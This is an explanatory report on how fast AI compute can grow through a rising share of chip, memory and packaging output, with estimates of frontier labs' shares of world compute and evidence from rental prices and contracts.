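# How far AI compute can grow by taking a larger share of the world's chip production

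## How AI chips are made and how AI compute is counted

AI compute is the computing power of chips built to train and run AI models. Developers with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, which is why many forecasts of AI progress begin with a forecast of compute. The world's supply has roughly tripled each year since 2022, while the overall chip industry has grown much more slowly.

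That record reflects two kinds of growth. One is share capture, in which AI takes wafers, memory, electricity and capital that would otherwise go to phones, PCs and other uses, and the leading AI laboratories take a larger share of existing AI chips. The other is output growth, in which factories make more silicon or designers get more computing out of each piece. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, share capture must eventually end, and compute will then grow only as fast as factories expand and chips improve. How soon that happens depends on how much of each input AI already uses. The easiest way to see these inputs is to follow one chip from order to operation.

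### From order to operation

The American company Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to the research organization Epoch AI. Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centers, account for much of the rest. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Engineers design each chip for one manufacturing process, using technical data from the factory that will make it, so they cannot simply take a finished design elsewhere.

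Nvidia's best-selling AI chip by late 2025 was the B300. Before any B300 is made, Nvidia has to reserve factory capacity and order materials. By the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, it had committed $279 billion to supply and capacity, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*.

The processor begins as a wafer, a polished silicon disc 300 mm across, at the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for leading-edge logic, meaning processor chips made with the processes sold as 5 nm and below. Over hundreds of steps, its machines deposit thin layers of material on the wafer, print patterns on them with light and etch parts of them away, until the wafer carries trillions of transistors and the wiring between them. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC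 has to build a cleanroom, a dust-free factory floor, before it can install any of these machines. Once the layers are finished, machines cut the wafer into dies, the rectangular pieces that become chips. Each B300 needs two working dies. On advanced processes, typically 50% to 85% of the dies work, and larger dies fail more often.

A processor this fast also needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it, compared with 80 on the H100, the Nvidia chip most widely used in AI in 2023 and 2024.

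TSMC mounts the dies and the memory on a shared base full of fine wiring, using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components notes that TSMC essentially controls this packaging capacity as well. When packaging fails, the dies and the memory on the failed package are scrapped too.

Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build many of the finished chips into servers, and Nvidia's recent chips usually come in racks of 72. Most racks go to a few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia's B300 chip can draw 1,400 watts, and a data center needs roughly twice the power its chips draw, because the other server components, the network and the facility itself also use electricity.

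Epoch AI's estimates of how long this takes differ. In its analysis of supply chain constraints, it assumes that TSMC fabricates the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. The FAQ gives 12 weeks for logic. The *Methodology* for its component data gives 10 weeks, counting from the completed wafer, with a range of 8 to 14. Installation takes additional time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get hardware from delivery into paid use, though by late 2025 it needed only weeks. If manufacture takes 16 weeks and installation takes three months, a chip that starts work in December 2026 used wafer capacity around May.

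### Wafers, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Chipmakers measure factory capacity in wafers per month. TSMC's CoWoS lines could handle 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, according to industry reports that Epoch AI relies on. The computing power each wafer provides depends on the size of the dies, how many of them work, and how much arithmetic the designer gets from each.

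Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's H100e as the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second, divided by the same figure for the H100. AI developers now widely use 8-bit numbers, which are short and low-precision. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100e. These figures are based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

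Data center builders count in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. A figure in gigawatts may cover only the chips or the whole data center. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e, with the chips alone drawing over 10 GW. The data centers housing them would need about twice that.

Growth rates can be quite different depending on which of the three units is used. The figures below are from Epoch AI's chip data, except for the last column, which is calculated from the other two.

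| Chip | H100e per chip | Maximum chip power (watts) | H100e per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 700 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | 1,200 | 2.1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.53 | 1,400 | 1.8 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 | 960 | 2.4 |

A company that replaces H100s with B200s gets about 50% more arithmetic from the same electricity, so its compute grows even if its power capacity doesn't. OpenAI disclosed data center capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, or about threefold growth each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100e, which is about fourfold growth each year. Both rates are correct, but using one in place of the other would distort any forecast that runs for several years.

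H100e also has a weakness, which is that it doesn't count memory. The B300 performs no more 8-bit operations than the B200 and draws more power, so it is no improvement by this measure, yet it seems to cost 10% to 20% more. Buyers are mainly paying for 50% more memory, which matters a great deal when a model is serving users. A newer index that counts memory and the links between chips shows much faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit compute. H100e remains the best single unit for comparing chips with the factories that make them, but it probably understates how much more useful work the newest chips can do.

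### The installed base and yearly additions

Growth rates also depend on whether one counts all the AI chips in operation (the installed base) or only the new ones in a given year (the yearly additions). By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e in total, but not all were running. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100e were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

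The total sold tripled during 2025, and additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. Together these figures imply additions of about 13 million H100e in 2025 and 5 million in 2024. If additions had then stayed at 13 million a year, the total would still have risen by two thirds in 2026, to 33 million, and by another 40% in 2027. A slowdown in production therefore takes years to fully affect the total's growth, and the two grow at the same rate only after additions have grown at a steady rate for some time.

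Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total. This overstates the total only slightly at present, because chips last several years and most of the total comes from the last two years of sales. The overstatement would be larger if growth slowed, because old chips would then make up more of the total.

### How fast AI compute has grown

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that total AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. Epoch fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so the rate strictly applies to the capacity added each quarter rather than to the total.

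A second estimate, which Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published on October 29, 2026, is lower. Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, Epoch AI now finds, or a doubling every nine months, after growth of roughly sixfold in 2023. The main reason for the gap is the period. The January trend line includes 2023, when demand jumped after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Nvidia had a much better chip to sell. Adding up the January data by quarter gives about 91,000 H100e sold in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, a 5.9-fold rise. Sales of the H100 and its close variant the H200 went from 32,000 to 422,000 in those twelve months. (These sums cover only Nvidia and Google, as the data for other designers start in 2024.)

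A jump like that is hard to repeat from a larger base, so the rate since 2024 is a better starting point for a forecast. There are signs that growth has slowed further since then, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia (2026) announced with its results for the quarter ending in July that its next generation, Rubin, was in full production, but it had not yet booked any Rubin sales, so those chips will enter the figures later.

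### Counting chips from revenue

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many AI chips they sell, so all these numbers are inferred. To estimate Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with the company's reported revenue from AI computing hardware, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly based on executives' remarks to investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 in 2024. The price is the weakest part of the estimate because some buyers pay for bare chips and others for whole servers, and large customers negotiate.

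Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave shipment figures in late 2025 that allow a rare check on Epoch's model. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one (B200 and B300) through October, excluding China. Epoch's figures were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for the older chips and 15% too low for the newer ones. The errors partly cancel when the chips are counted in H100e, and the model's total is about 7% too low, which is good agreement for an estimate of this kind.

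The other companies' chips are harder to estimate. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so the estimate needs Google's share of Broadcom's revenue, a production cost for each chip and a guess at Broadcom's profit margin. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a revision to this model that included lower margins raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5%. The figures for Amazon are the least certain. Most of the 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it.

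Growth rates are more reliable than totals because errors that stay the same from year to year cancel out. Errors that change with each chip generation can still distort growth rates, but a cruder calculation gives a similar result. Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026 was $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier. AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Combining these increases gives growth of about 2.7 times, close to the 2.5 in the October estimate, although Nvidia's revenue also includes networking equipment and gaming chips.

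Additions of AI compute grew faster in 2025 than the output of the factories that supply it, and no plausible error in these counts is large enough to explain the difference. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show world output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers rising from about 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025, a factor of about 1.5. Additions of AI compute rose by a factor of 2.7. The remaining factor of about 1.8, which is larger than the contribution from new wafers, must have come from better chips and from capacity that used to serve other customers.

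## The arithmetic of growing by share and growing by output

To separate the effect of better chips from that of a larger share of the wafers, it helps to write out where each year's additions come from:

compute added in a year = total wafers × AI's share of wafers × compute per wafer

Last year's installed base, plus this amount, minus the chips that owners retire, gives the new installed base.

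The growth factors of the three terms multiply in the same way. *Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, extrapolated a trend in which computing power per unit of chip area rises 1.35-fold a year. If compute per wafer rose at that rate in 2025, the 2.7-fold growth in additions breaks down into 1.5 for more wafers, 1.35 for better chips and 1.33 for AI's larger share of wafers. The share factor is rough because it ignores the months between a finished wafer and a finished chip, and because it includes any error in the other two factors.

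A second equation leads from the installed base to a single AI model:

training compute = installed base × the lab's share × fraction spent on training × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a developer achieves in practice. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes the gap between peak and achieved speed as large. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e and a lab controls 10% of them. The lab uses half of its chips for a 100-day training run at 40% utilization. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the run uses about 3.5 × 10^27 operations.

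Utilization, AI's share of wafers, the lab's share and the fraction spent on training can't exceed 1. The lab in the example could make its run at most 50 times larger in the same 100 days without anyone making another chip. That would require it to control every AI chip in the world, use them for nothing else and run them all at peak speed, so the practical limit is far lower. Training time has no such cap, but labs gain little by extending it, because a very long run ends with outdated chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) assumed runs of two to nine months.

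Total wafers and compute per wafer have no such ceiling. Money, construction time and physics can slow their growth, but doubling either one does not make the next doubling arithmetically impossible.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the world's total AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The periods differ, but the gap suggests that changes in the lab-level fractions have added roughly another 1.5-fold a year, as labs took a larger share of the world's chips, used more of them for training, or ran them harder and longer.

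### How long a share can keep rising

Let *s* be AI's share of some product today and *c* the highest share it can reach in practice. AI's use of the product grows by a factor *a* each year, and total output grows by a factor *g*. After *t* years, AI's share is *s* × (*a*/*g*)^*t*. Setting this equal to *c* and solving for *t* gives the time until the share reaches its ceiling:

T = ln(*c*/*s*) ÷ ln(*a*/*g*)

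The ratio *c*/*s* is the headroom. The formula only applies if *a* is larger than *g*, since otherwise the share never rises.

Suppose a special glass, invented for this example, goes into both AI servers and televisions. AI buys 10% of it and could buy at most 80%, so its share has headroom to grow 8-fold. Total output grows by 20% a year. If AI's purchases triple every year, its share grows 2.5-fold a year and reaches the ceiling in about 2.3 years. If AI had started with only 5% of the glass, the headroom would be twice as large, but AI would reach the ceiling only nine months later. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates.

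| Yearly growth factor of AI's purchases | Years to the ceiling from a 10% share | Years to the ceiling from a 5% share | Months gained by doubling the headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.3 | 12.4 | 37 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 9 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 7 |

When AI grows fast, an error in estimating today's share or the ceiling makes little difference to how long AI can keep growing by taking share. If purchases triple each year, a ceiling of 100% instead of 80% would add only three months.

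Errors in the growth rates matter more, and an easy one is to use the growth in AI compute for *a*. The factor should be the growth in AI's use of the product, which is slower if newer chips need less of the product for the same computing power. Dividing the 2.5-fold yearly growth in compute additions since 2024 by the 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chips gives yearly growth of about 1.85-fold in the wafers AI uses. This is close to TSMC's projection, reported in The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*, that demand for AI accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or about 1.8-fold a year. In the glass example, a growth factor of 2.5 gives 2.8 years to the ceiling and a factor of 1.8 gives 5.1 years, so using compute growth by mistake would cut the estimate almost in half.

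There is also little warning before a fast-growing share reaches its ceiling. If purchases tripled each year, AI would have about 13% of the glass two years before reaching the ceiling and 32% one year before. Once it reached the ceiling, its purchases could grow by only 20% a year.

### Why the installed base slows later

When AI companies stop gaining share of chip production, growth in the installed base would slow with a delay, as it would after any other slowdown in additions. Suppose AI companies add 1 unit of compute in the first year, 2.5 in the second and 6.25 in the third, and factories then stop increasing their output of AI compute, so additions stay at 6.25 a year. The installed base grows by 179% in the third year, to 9.75 units, and still grows by 64%, 39% and 28% in the next three years.

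Additions need not stay flat once AI's share of chip production stops rising, because factories would still expand and chips would still improve. If additions kept growing by 20% a year, the installed base would grow by 77%, 52% and 41% over the same three years, and its growth rate would take many more years to settle at 20%. Retirements would slow this growth. With flat additions and chips that all last six years, the installed base would stop growing after five more years, because each year's new chips would only replace old ones.

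A slowdown shows up first in wafer orders, then in additions, and last in the installed base, which might still be growing 77% when share capture has little room left. A lab that is taking a larger share of the installed base can also miss the slowdown for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic already seem to be growing their compute faster than the industry, according to Epoch AI.

### The scarcest input

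The exhaustion formula covers one product at a time, but an AI chip needs logic dies, memory and packaging, plus a data center with power to run it. These inputs cannot replace one another, so the scarcest one determines how many chips can run. If there is enough logic for 10 million chips, packaging for 8 million, power for 7 million and memory for 6 million, only 6 million chips can run. Extra logic adds nothing, and 50% more memory adds only 1 million chips, because power then becomes the limit.

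A low share of one input doesn't guarantee that AI compute can grow fast. In 2025 AI used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI. Memory and packaging were therefore the bottleneck, and AI could not yet use most of the remaining logic capacity.

Once AI uses 90% of an input, its use of that input can grow only about as fast as total output, but that may still be very fast. TSMC has forecast that its CoWoS capacity will grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, far faster than it could expand all its factories together.

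Output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was on course to double or triple in 2024, but as Epoch AI noted that year, much of the increase came from capacity that had been making ordinary DRAM. Such an increase counts as output growth when measured against total HBM production, but as a gain in share when measured against all DRAM production. The wider total is usually the better guide to how long growth can last, because it shows how much capacity is left to convert.

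Taking wafers from other users can also increase the need for electricity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this point in *Situational Awareness* (2024) and credited it to the researcher Carl Shulman. Smartphones accounted for close to half of demand for leading-edge chips, but a phone's processor sits idle most of the time, while AI chips run near full power around the clock. If TSMC uses a wafer for AI chips instead of phone chips, the world's electricity demand rises even though its wafer output stays the same.

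The rule is strictest in the short run, because designers can eventually build chips that need less of whatever is scarce. By 2024, Nvidia was finding alternatives to CoWoS.

### Why prices make the change gradual

In the formula, AI's purchases also grow at full speed until the share hits its ceiling, then slow abruptly. Rising prices make the slowdown more gradual. To get more wafers, AI companies first outbid the buyers who value them least, such as makers of cheaper devices that can use an older process. The remaining buyers are willing to pay more, so each further increase in share costs more than the last. At higher prices, AI companies get fewer wafers for their money, and chipmakers have more reason to build factories. Both effects narrow the gap between *a* and *g* before AI reaches the ceiling.

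How much they narrow it depends on how much more AI companies can pay than other buyers. In 2024, Epoch AI thought it plausible that Nvidia, with its high profit margins, could outbid Apple and Qualcomm for advanced wafers, but it left this out of its main forecast. Apple had already dominated one process, taking about 90% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2023.

A simple way to model the gradual version is to apply the constant growth factor to the ratio of AI's purchases to everyone else's, rather than to AI's share. In the glass example, this ratio starts at 10 to 90. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, AI's share rises from 10% to 22%, 41%, 63% and 81% in successive years. The share passes 80% after 3.9 years, compared with 2.3 under the original formula. AI's purchases grow 2.6-fold in the first year but only 1.5-fold in the fourth.

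Real markets may not follow this curve, but it is fairly clear that prices make AI reach the ceiling later and make its growth start to slow sooner. A date from the formula is best read as the earliest that AI could reach the ceiling if its current growth continued.

### How earlier forecasts treated the distinction

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need, applied an early version of the idea to spending. It assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of US GDP, then grow by 3% a year, about as fast as the economy.

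Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) extended that work and applied the distinction to chips. Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The answer depended partly on how fast the largest training run could grow, so he expressed the number of chips in that run as the number of chips in the world times the fraction the run used.

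Davidson put the realistic maximum for a training run at about 10% of the world's computing for a year, which a developer could reach by using 30% of all chips for four months. That came to between 2 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 operations. The range is wide largely because the higher figure includes the processors in phones, while the lower one counts only separate graphics processors. The largest publicly known run as of July 2022 had used about 2 × 10^24 operations, so runs could grow 1,000 to 10,000 times larger without any new chips. Davidson expected the remaining room for growth to shrink to 10 to 100 times by 2030.

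Davidson estimated that chip production could grow about 25% a year in an all-out effort, based on TSMC's revenue, wartime munitions output and the time it takes to build a chip factory. The market for AI chips was growing faster than that, but he gave this little weight because the growth was probably due to "displacing production of other chips" rather than to higher total output.

In Davidson's central estimate, the hardware for the largest run would grow about 2.6-fold a year while the fraction was rising, and 1.25-fold once the fraction reached its cap. The summary that Open Philanthropy published also counts better chips and algorithms, and in it growth falls from about fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. The fraction rises faster in the summary than in the full report. Davidson called the inputs "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The model leaves out rising chip prices,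 and its single fraction combines AI's share of chips, the lab's share and the part used for training.

Davidson was mainly concerned with what might happen if AI could still greatly increase its share of chip production. One company could buy most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and make its largest training run 100 times bigger, which might carry AI through a wide range of abilities very suddenly. Davidson acknowledged that larger training runs early on make such a jump less likely, because they leave less room for growth. He did not conclude that labs should scale up faster, since that could also bring advanced AI sooner and leave less time to prepare.

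A year later Aschenbrenner estimated AI's share of wafers directly. He started from 5 to 10 million H100e of AI chips made in 2024 and about 35 H100s per wafer, which gave 150,000 to 300,000 wafers a year. TSMC could make about 3 million wafers a year on its 5 nm and 3 nm processes, or 4.8 million with 7 nm included, so AI's share was about 3% to 10%. Assuming that AI investment would double every year, he projected that AI would need about 25% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity around 2026, all of it around 2028 and four times that capacity around 2030.

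These percentages refer to capacity in 2024, so they overstate AI's share of later output. Aschenbrenner noted that TSMC had roughly doubled in five years. If it kept that pace, AI would need about 57% of the wafers in 2028 and 100% in 2029. He concluded that TSMC would have to expand at least twice as fast as before, though he expected power to be a tighter limit than chips. His range for 2024 production has held up reasonably well, since Epoch AI's later count falls near the bottom of it. More recently, SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* put AI at just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026, although N3 is only part of the capacity Aschenbrenner counted.

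In 2024, Epoch AI's main forecast assumed that data center GPUs would get only about 20% of leading-edge wafers through 2030. As an upper bound, it estimated that giving them all of TSMC's capacity at 5 nm and below would allow roughly ten times as much compute.

In April 2025, Dean projected that the leading AI company's compute would grow 40-fold by the end of 2027, with about 10-fold coming from growth in the world's stock of chips and 4-fold from the company's larger share of it. He expected packaging and HBM to limit production until then, with the area of AI chips produced growing 1.65-fold a year. After 2027, wafer limits would slow that growth to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving at the same rate, the amount of compute added each year would then grow about 1.7-fold annually, down from about 2.2-fold.

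## Frontier labs' share of existing AI compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If they can pay more than other customers, they can take a larger share of the world's chips, as Dean projected for the leading company, and add compute faster than factories add chips. Google and Meta own most of their chips and can move them from other work to their AI labs.

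While total AI compute is growing, a lab can gain share without taking chips from anyone. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, use 20 of them. In a year the total grows 2.6-fold, about the rate Epoch AI found for 8-bit compute in 2026, and the labs' compute grows fourfold. The labs need 60 of the 160 new units. Their share rises from 20% to 31%, while everyone else's compute grows from 80 units to 180.

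At the same rates, the labs would need 58% of the new units in the second year and 89% in the third. In the fourth year, they would need more compute than the whole world has.

### What the labs had at the end of 2025

The best public estimates of the labs' shares come from a study Josh You published for Epoch AI in May 2026. He describes the estimates as more tentative than Epoch's usual data. They cover the compute each lab uses, whoever owns the chips.

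OpenAI, with about 1.7 million H100e, is the easiest to estimate because it disclosed its capacity of 1.9 GW. You's conversion from power to H100e assumes a mix of Nvidia chip generations, and the result would be up to 30% lower if the capacity figure includes cooling and other facility power. As a check, You divided the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible rental prices and got a broadly similar result. Neither method counts the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which might add about 25%.

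The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. An internal OpenAI memo estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, or about 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Applying these two ratios to OpenAI's compute gives about 0.7 million to 1.2 million H100e. The higher end is more likely, since Anthropic may have added much of its compute late in the year, and many of its chips are Amazon's relatively cheap Trainium2. One Amazon campus in Indiana alone gave it about 500,000 H100e. You settled on an estimate of 1 million H100e or more.

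xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100e in its two Colossus data centers in Memphis and perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 in total.

Compute use by Google's and Meta's AI labs is harder to estimate because the labs share chips with the rest of their companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, or roughly 4 million H100e in operation, but about half of its capacity went to its cloud business. Some of the cloud half ran Google DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and some of the rest ran systems unrelated to frontier AI. A rough guess is that DeepMind's work used slightly under half of Google's total. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute. By outside estimates, about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 went to recommendation systems, which choose the posts and ads users see. The two labs together probably used about 15% of the world's AI compute.

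The shares also depend on the lag between sale and operation. A longer lag lowers the world total but doesn't change OpenAI's figure, which covers capacity already in use. The table shows this effect with You's estimates, using 1 million H100e for Anthropic and 650,000 for xAI. The combined share of DeepMind and Meta stays the same because it is based on the fraction of chips their parent companies own.

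| | No lag | One quarter | Two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| World total in operation (million H100e) | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| OpenAI | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Anthropic | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| xAI | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepMind and Meta's lab | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| All five | 32% | 36% | 43% |

You's main scenario uses the one-quarter lag. Counting the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could raise the five labs' share by up to 5 percentage points. Their share exceeds half only if one counts those chips, uses the two-quarter lag, and also assumes a higher estimate for Anthropic, such as 1.4 million H100e. You's conclusion that the five labs probably had less than half is therefore fairly safe, though each lab's share is much less certain.

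### How long the labs can keep gaining share

This headroom could run out quickly. If two labs together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples, their share grows by a third annually. It doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches 80% in about five. The table shows results from the exhaustion formula for other growth rates.

| Labs' yearly growth factor | World's yearly growth factor | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% |
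|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

The result is very sensitive to the gap between the labs' growth rate and the world's. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold instead of threefold, the labs reach 80% about a year and a half sooner, because their compute makes up more of a smaller total. But if the labs' own growth also slows to threefold, they need almost ten years. The result also depends on the labs' starting share. The five labs together started closer to 40%, so their share only has to double to reach 80%.

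The labs' growth would probably slow well before 80%. If their compute quadruples while the total grows 2.6-fold, new chips can meet all their needs only until their share reaches about 53%. Beyond that, they would have to take chips that others are already using. The gradual version of the formula, which allows for rising prices, exactly doubles the time it takes to go from 20% to 80%, to almost ten years in You's example.

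It is also unclear whether the labs could ever reach 80%. The other users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely available models such as DeepSeek's, and businesses that use AI for video, biology or robotics. Some can pay well. Meta, for example, credited its recommendation systems with much of a 30% rise in the time people spent on Instagram videos. According to You, long contracts also already cover much of the cloud companies' capacity.

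### Where the extra chips come from

A lab that suddenly needs more compute can't get it quickly by ordering new chips. Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Until new orders arrive, the lab has to find existing chips or chips that suppliers have not yet promised to anyone.

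Expiring rental contracts are one source of existing chips for frontier labs. Many customers rented chips between 2023 and 2025 on contracts of six months to three years, and when those contracts end, the supplier can offer the chips to whoever pays the most. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, described AI labs crowding out other customers this way in an early 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He added that some cloud companies also had capacity they had not yet sold, or had planned to use internally and might now sell instead.

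Frontier labs can gain only a limited amount of compute by taking a larger share of what already exists. At CoreWeave, contracts longer than three years covered at least 98% of compute. OpenAI had signed mostly five-year deals, which secured its chips at earlier prices. Anthropic had committed more cautiously, to avoid going bankrupt if its revenue fell short, and then had to turn to suppliers it would previously have avoided.

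A cloud company can also use its own chips to run a lab's model for its customers and share the revenue with the lab. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's Claude models this way. The lab gains computing capacity to serve users without renting chips, but it has little control over the cloud company's chips and can't use them for training.

The largest known transfer between labs is Anthropic's rental of xAI's data centers. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 300,000 H100e. By June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that Anthropic had since agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion by 2029 under a much expanded deal. The payments reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers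 all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

The deal raises Anthropic's share of the world's compute, but the five labs' combined share stays the same because xAI's share falls by the same amount. The deal may still have brought idle chips into use. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* described SpaceX as earning money from "dormant capacity".

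Google and Meta can expand their labs' compute by reassigning chips they already have, without finding a supplier. Meta made frontier AI a much higher priority in late 2025 and promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". If Meta's chips were split evenly between recommendations and its lab, moving them all to the lab would double the lab's compute, but this could happen only once and would badly hurt the advertising business that pays for the chips. Meta has also rented capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so it competes with other labs for the same supply.

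DeepMind already uses almost half of Google's compute, so taking the rest would a little more than double its supply. But Google rents some of the rest to Anthropic, and if DeepMind took those chips back, the labs as a group would gain nothing. Anthropic has warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply most of its compute but also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs," according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

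### Rental prices as evidence of scarcity

Rents for old chips normally fall, but they should rise if the labs are competing for a limited supply. Patel estimated that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to buy and operate over five years, and that it might have rented for $2 in 2024. As newer chips offered more computing per dollar, its rent should then have dropped to about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Instead, some AI labs signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour.

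Patel's explanation is that customers can't get enough of the newest chips, so what they will pay for an H100 depends on what it can earn. Better models have increased those earnings, since the same chip can now produce more and better text. He did not name the labs or say how many contracts reached $2.40, so his account is better evidence of the direction of prices than of their average level.

In its study, Epoch AI also reported that GPU rental prices rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. It considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause, although demand for freely available models may have contributed.

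Anthropic seems to have paid even more for Colossus. At the June rate, $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs is about $5.30 per GPU-hour. Many of these GPUs are faster than an H100, so the price per H100e-hour is lower. If the roughly 105,000 GPUs beyond Colossus 1 are as fast as a B200, it is about $3, a quarter more than the highest H100 price Patel had seen.

Compute remained scarce into the autumn. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic told investors it spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute that cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. In the same quarter, SpaceX received about $5.03 billion from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Because the two amounts are so close, Colossus probably accounts for most of the expensive compute.

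SpaceX's lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that the company could easily find other customers for Colossus "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity". SpaceX had a reason to emphasize the shortage, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic, but the prices support the claim that compute is scarce.

### The labs' position in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have probably continued to gain share since You's estimates. In the first half of 2026, outside forecasters expected each to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. That would give OpenAI nearly 7 million H100e, about four times as much compute as a year earlier. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Renting a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year, according to figures in the Patel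 interview, so $50 billion would pay for an average of about 4 to 5 GW over the year, which fits the forecasts.

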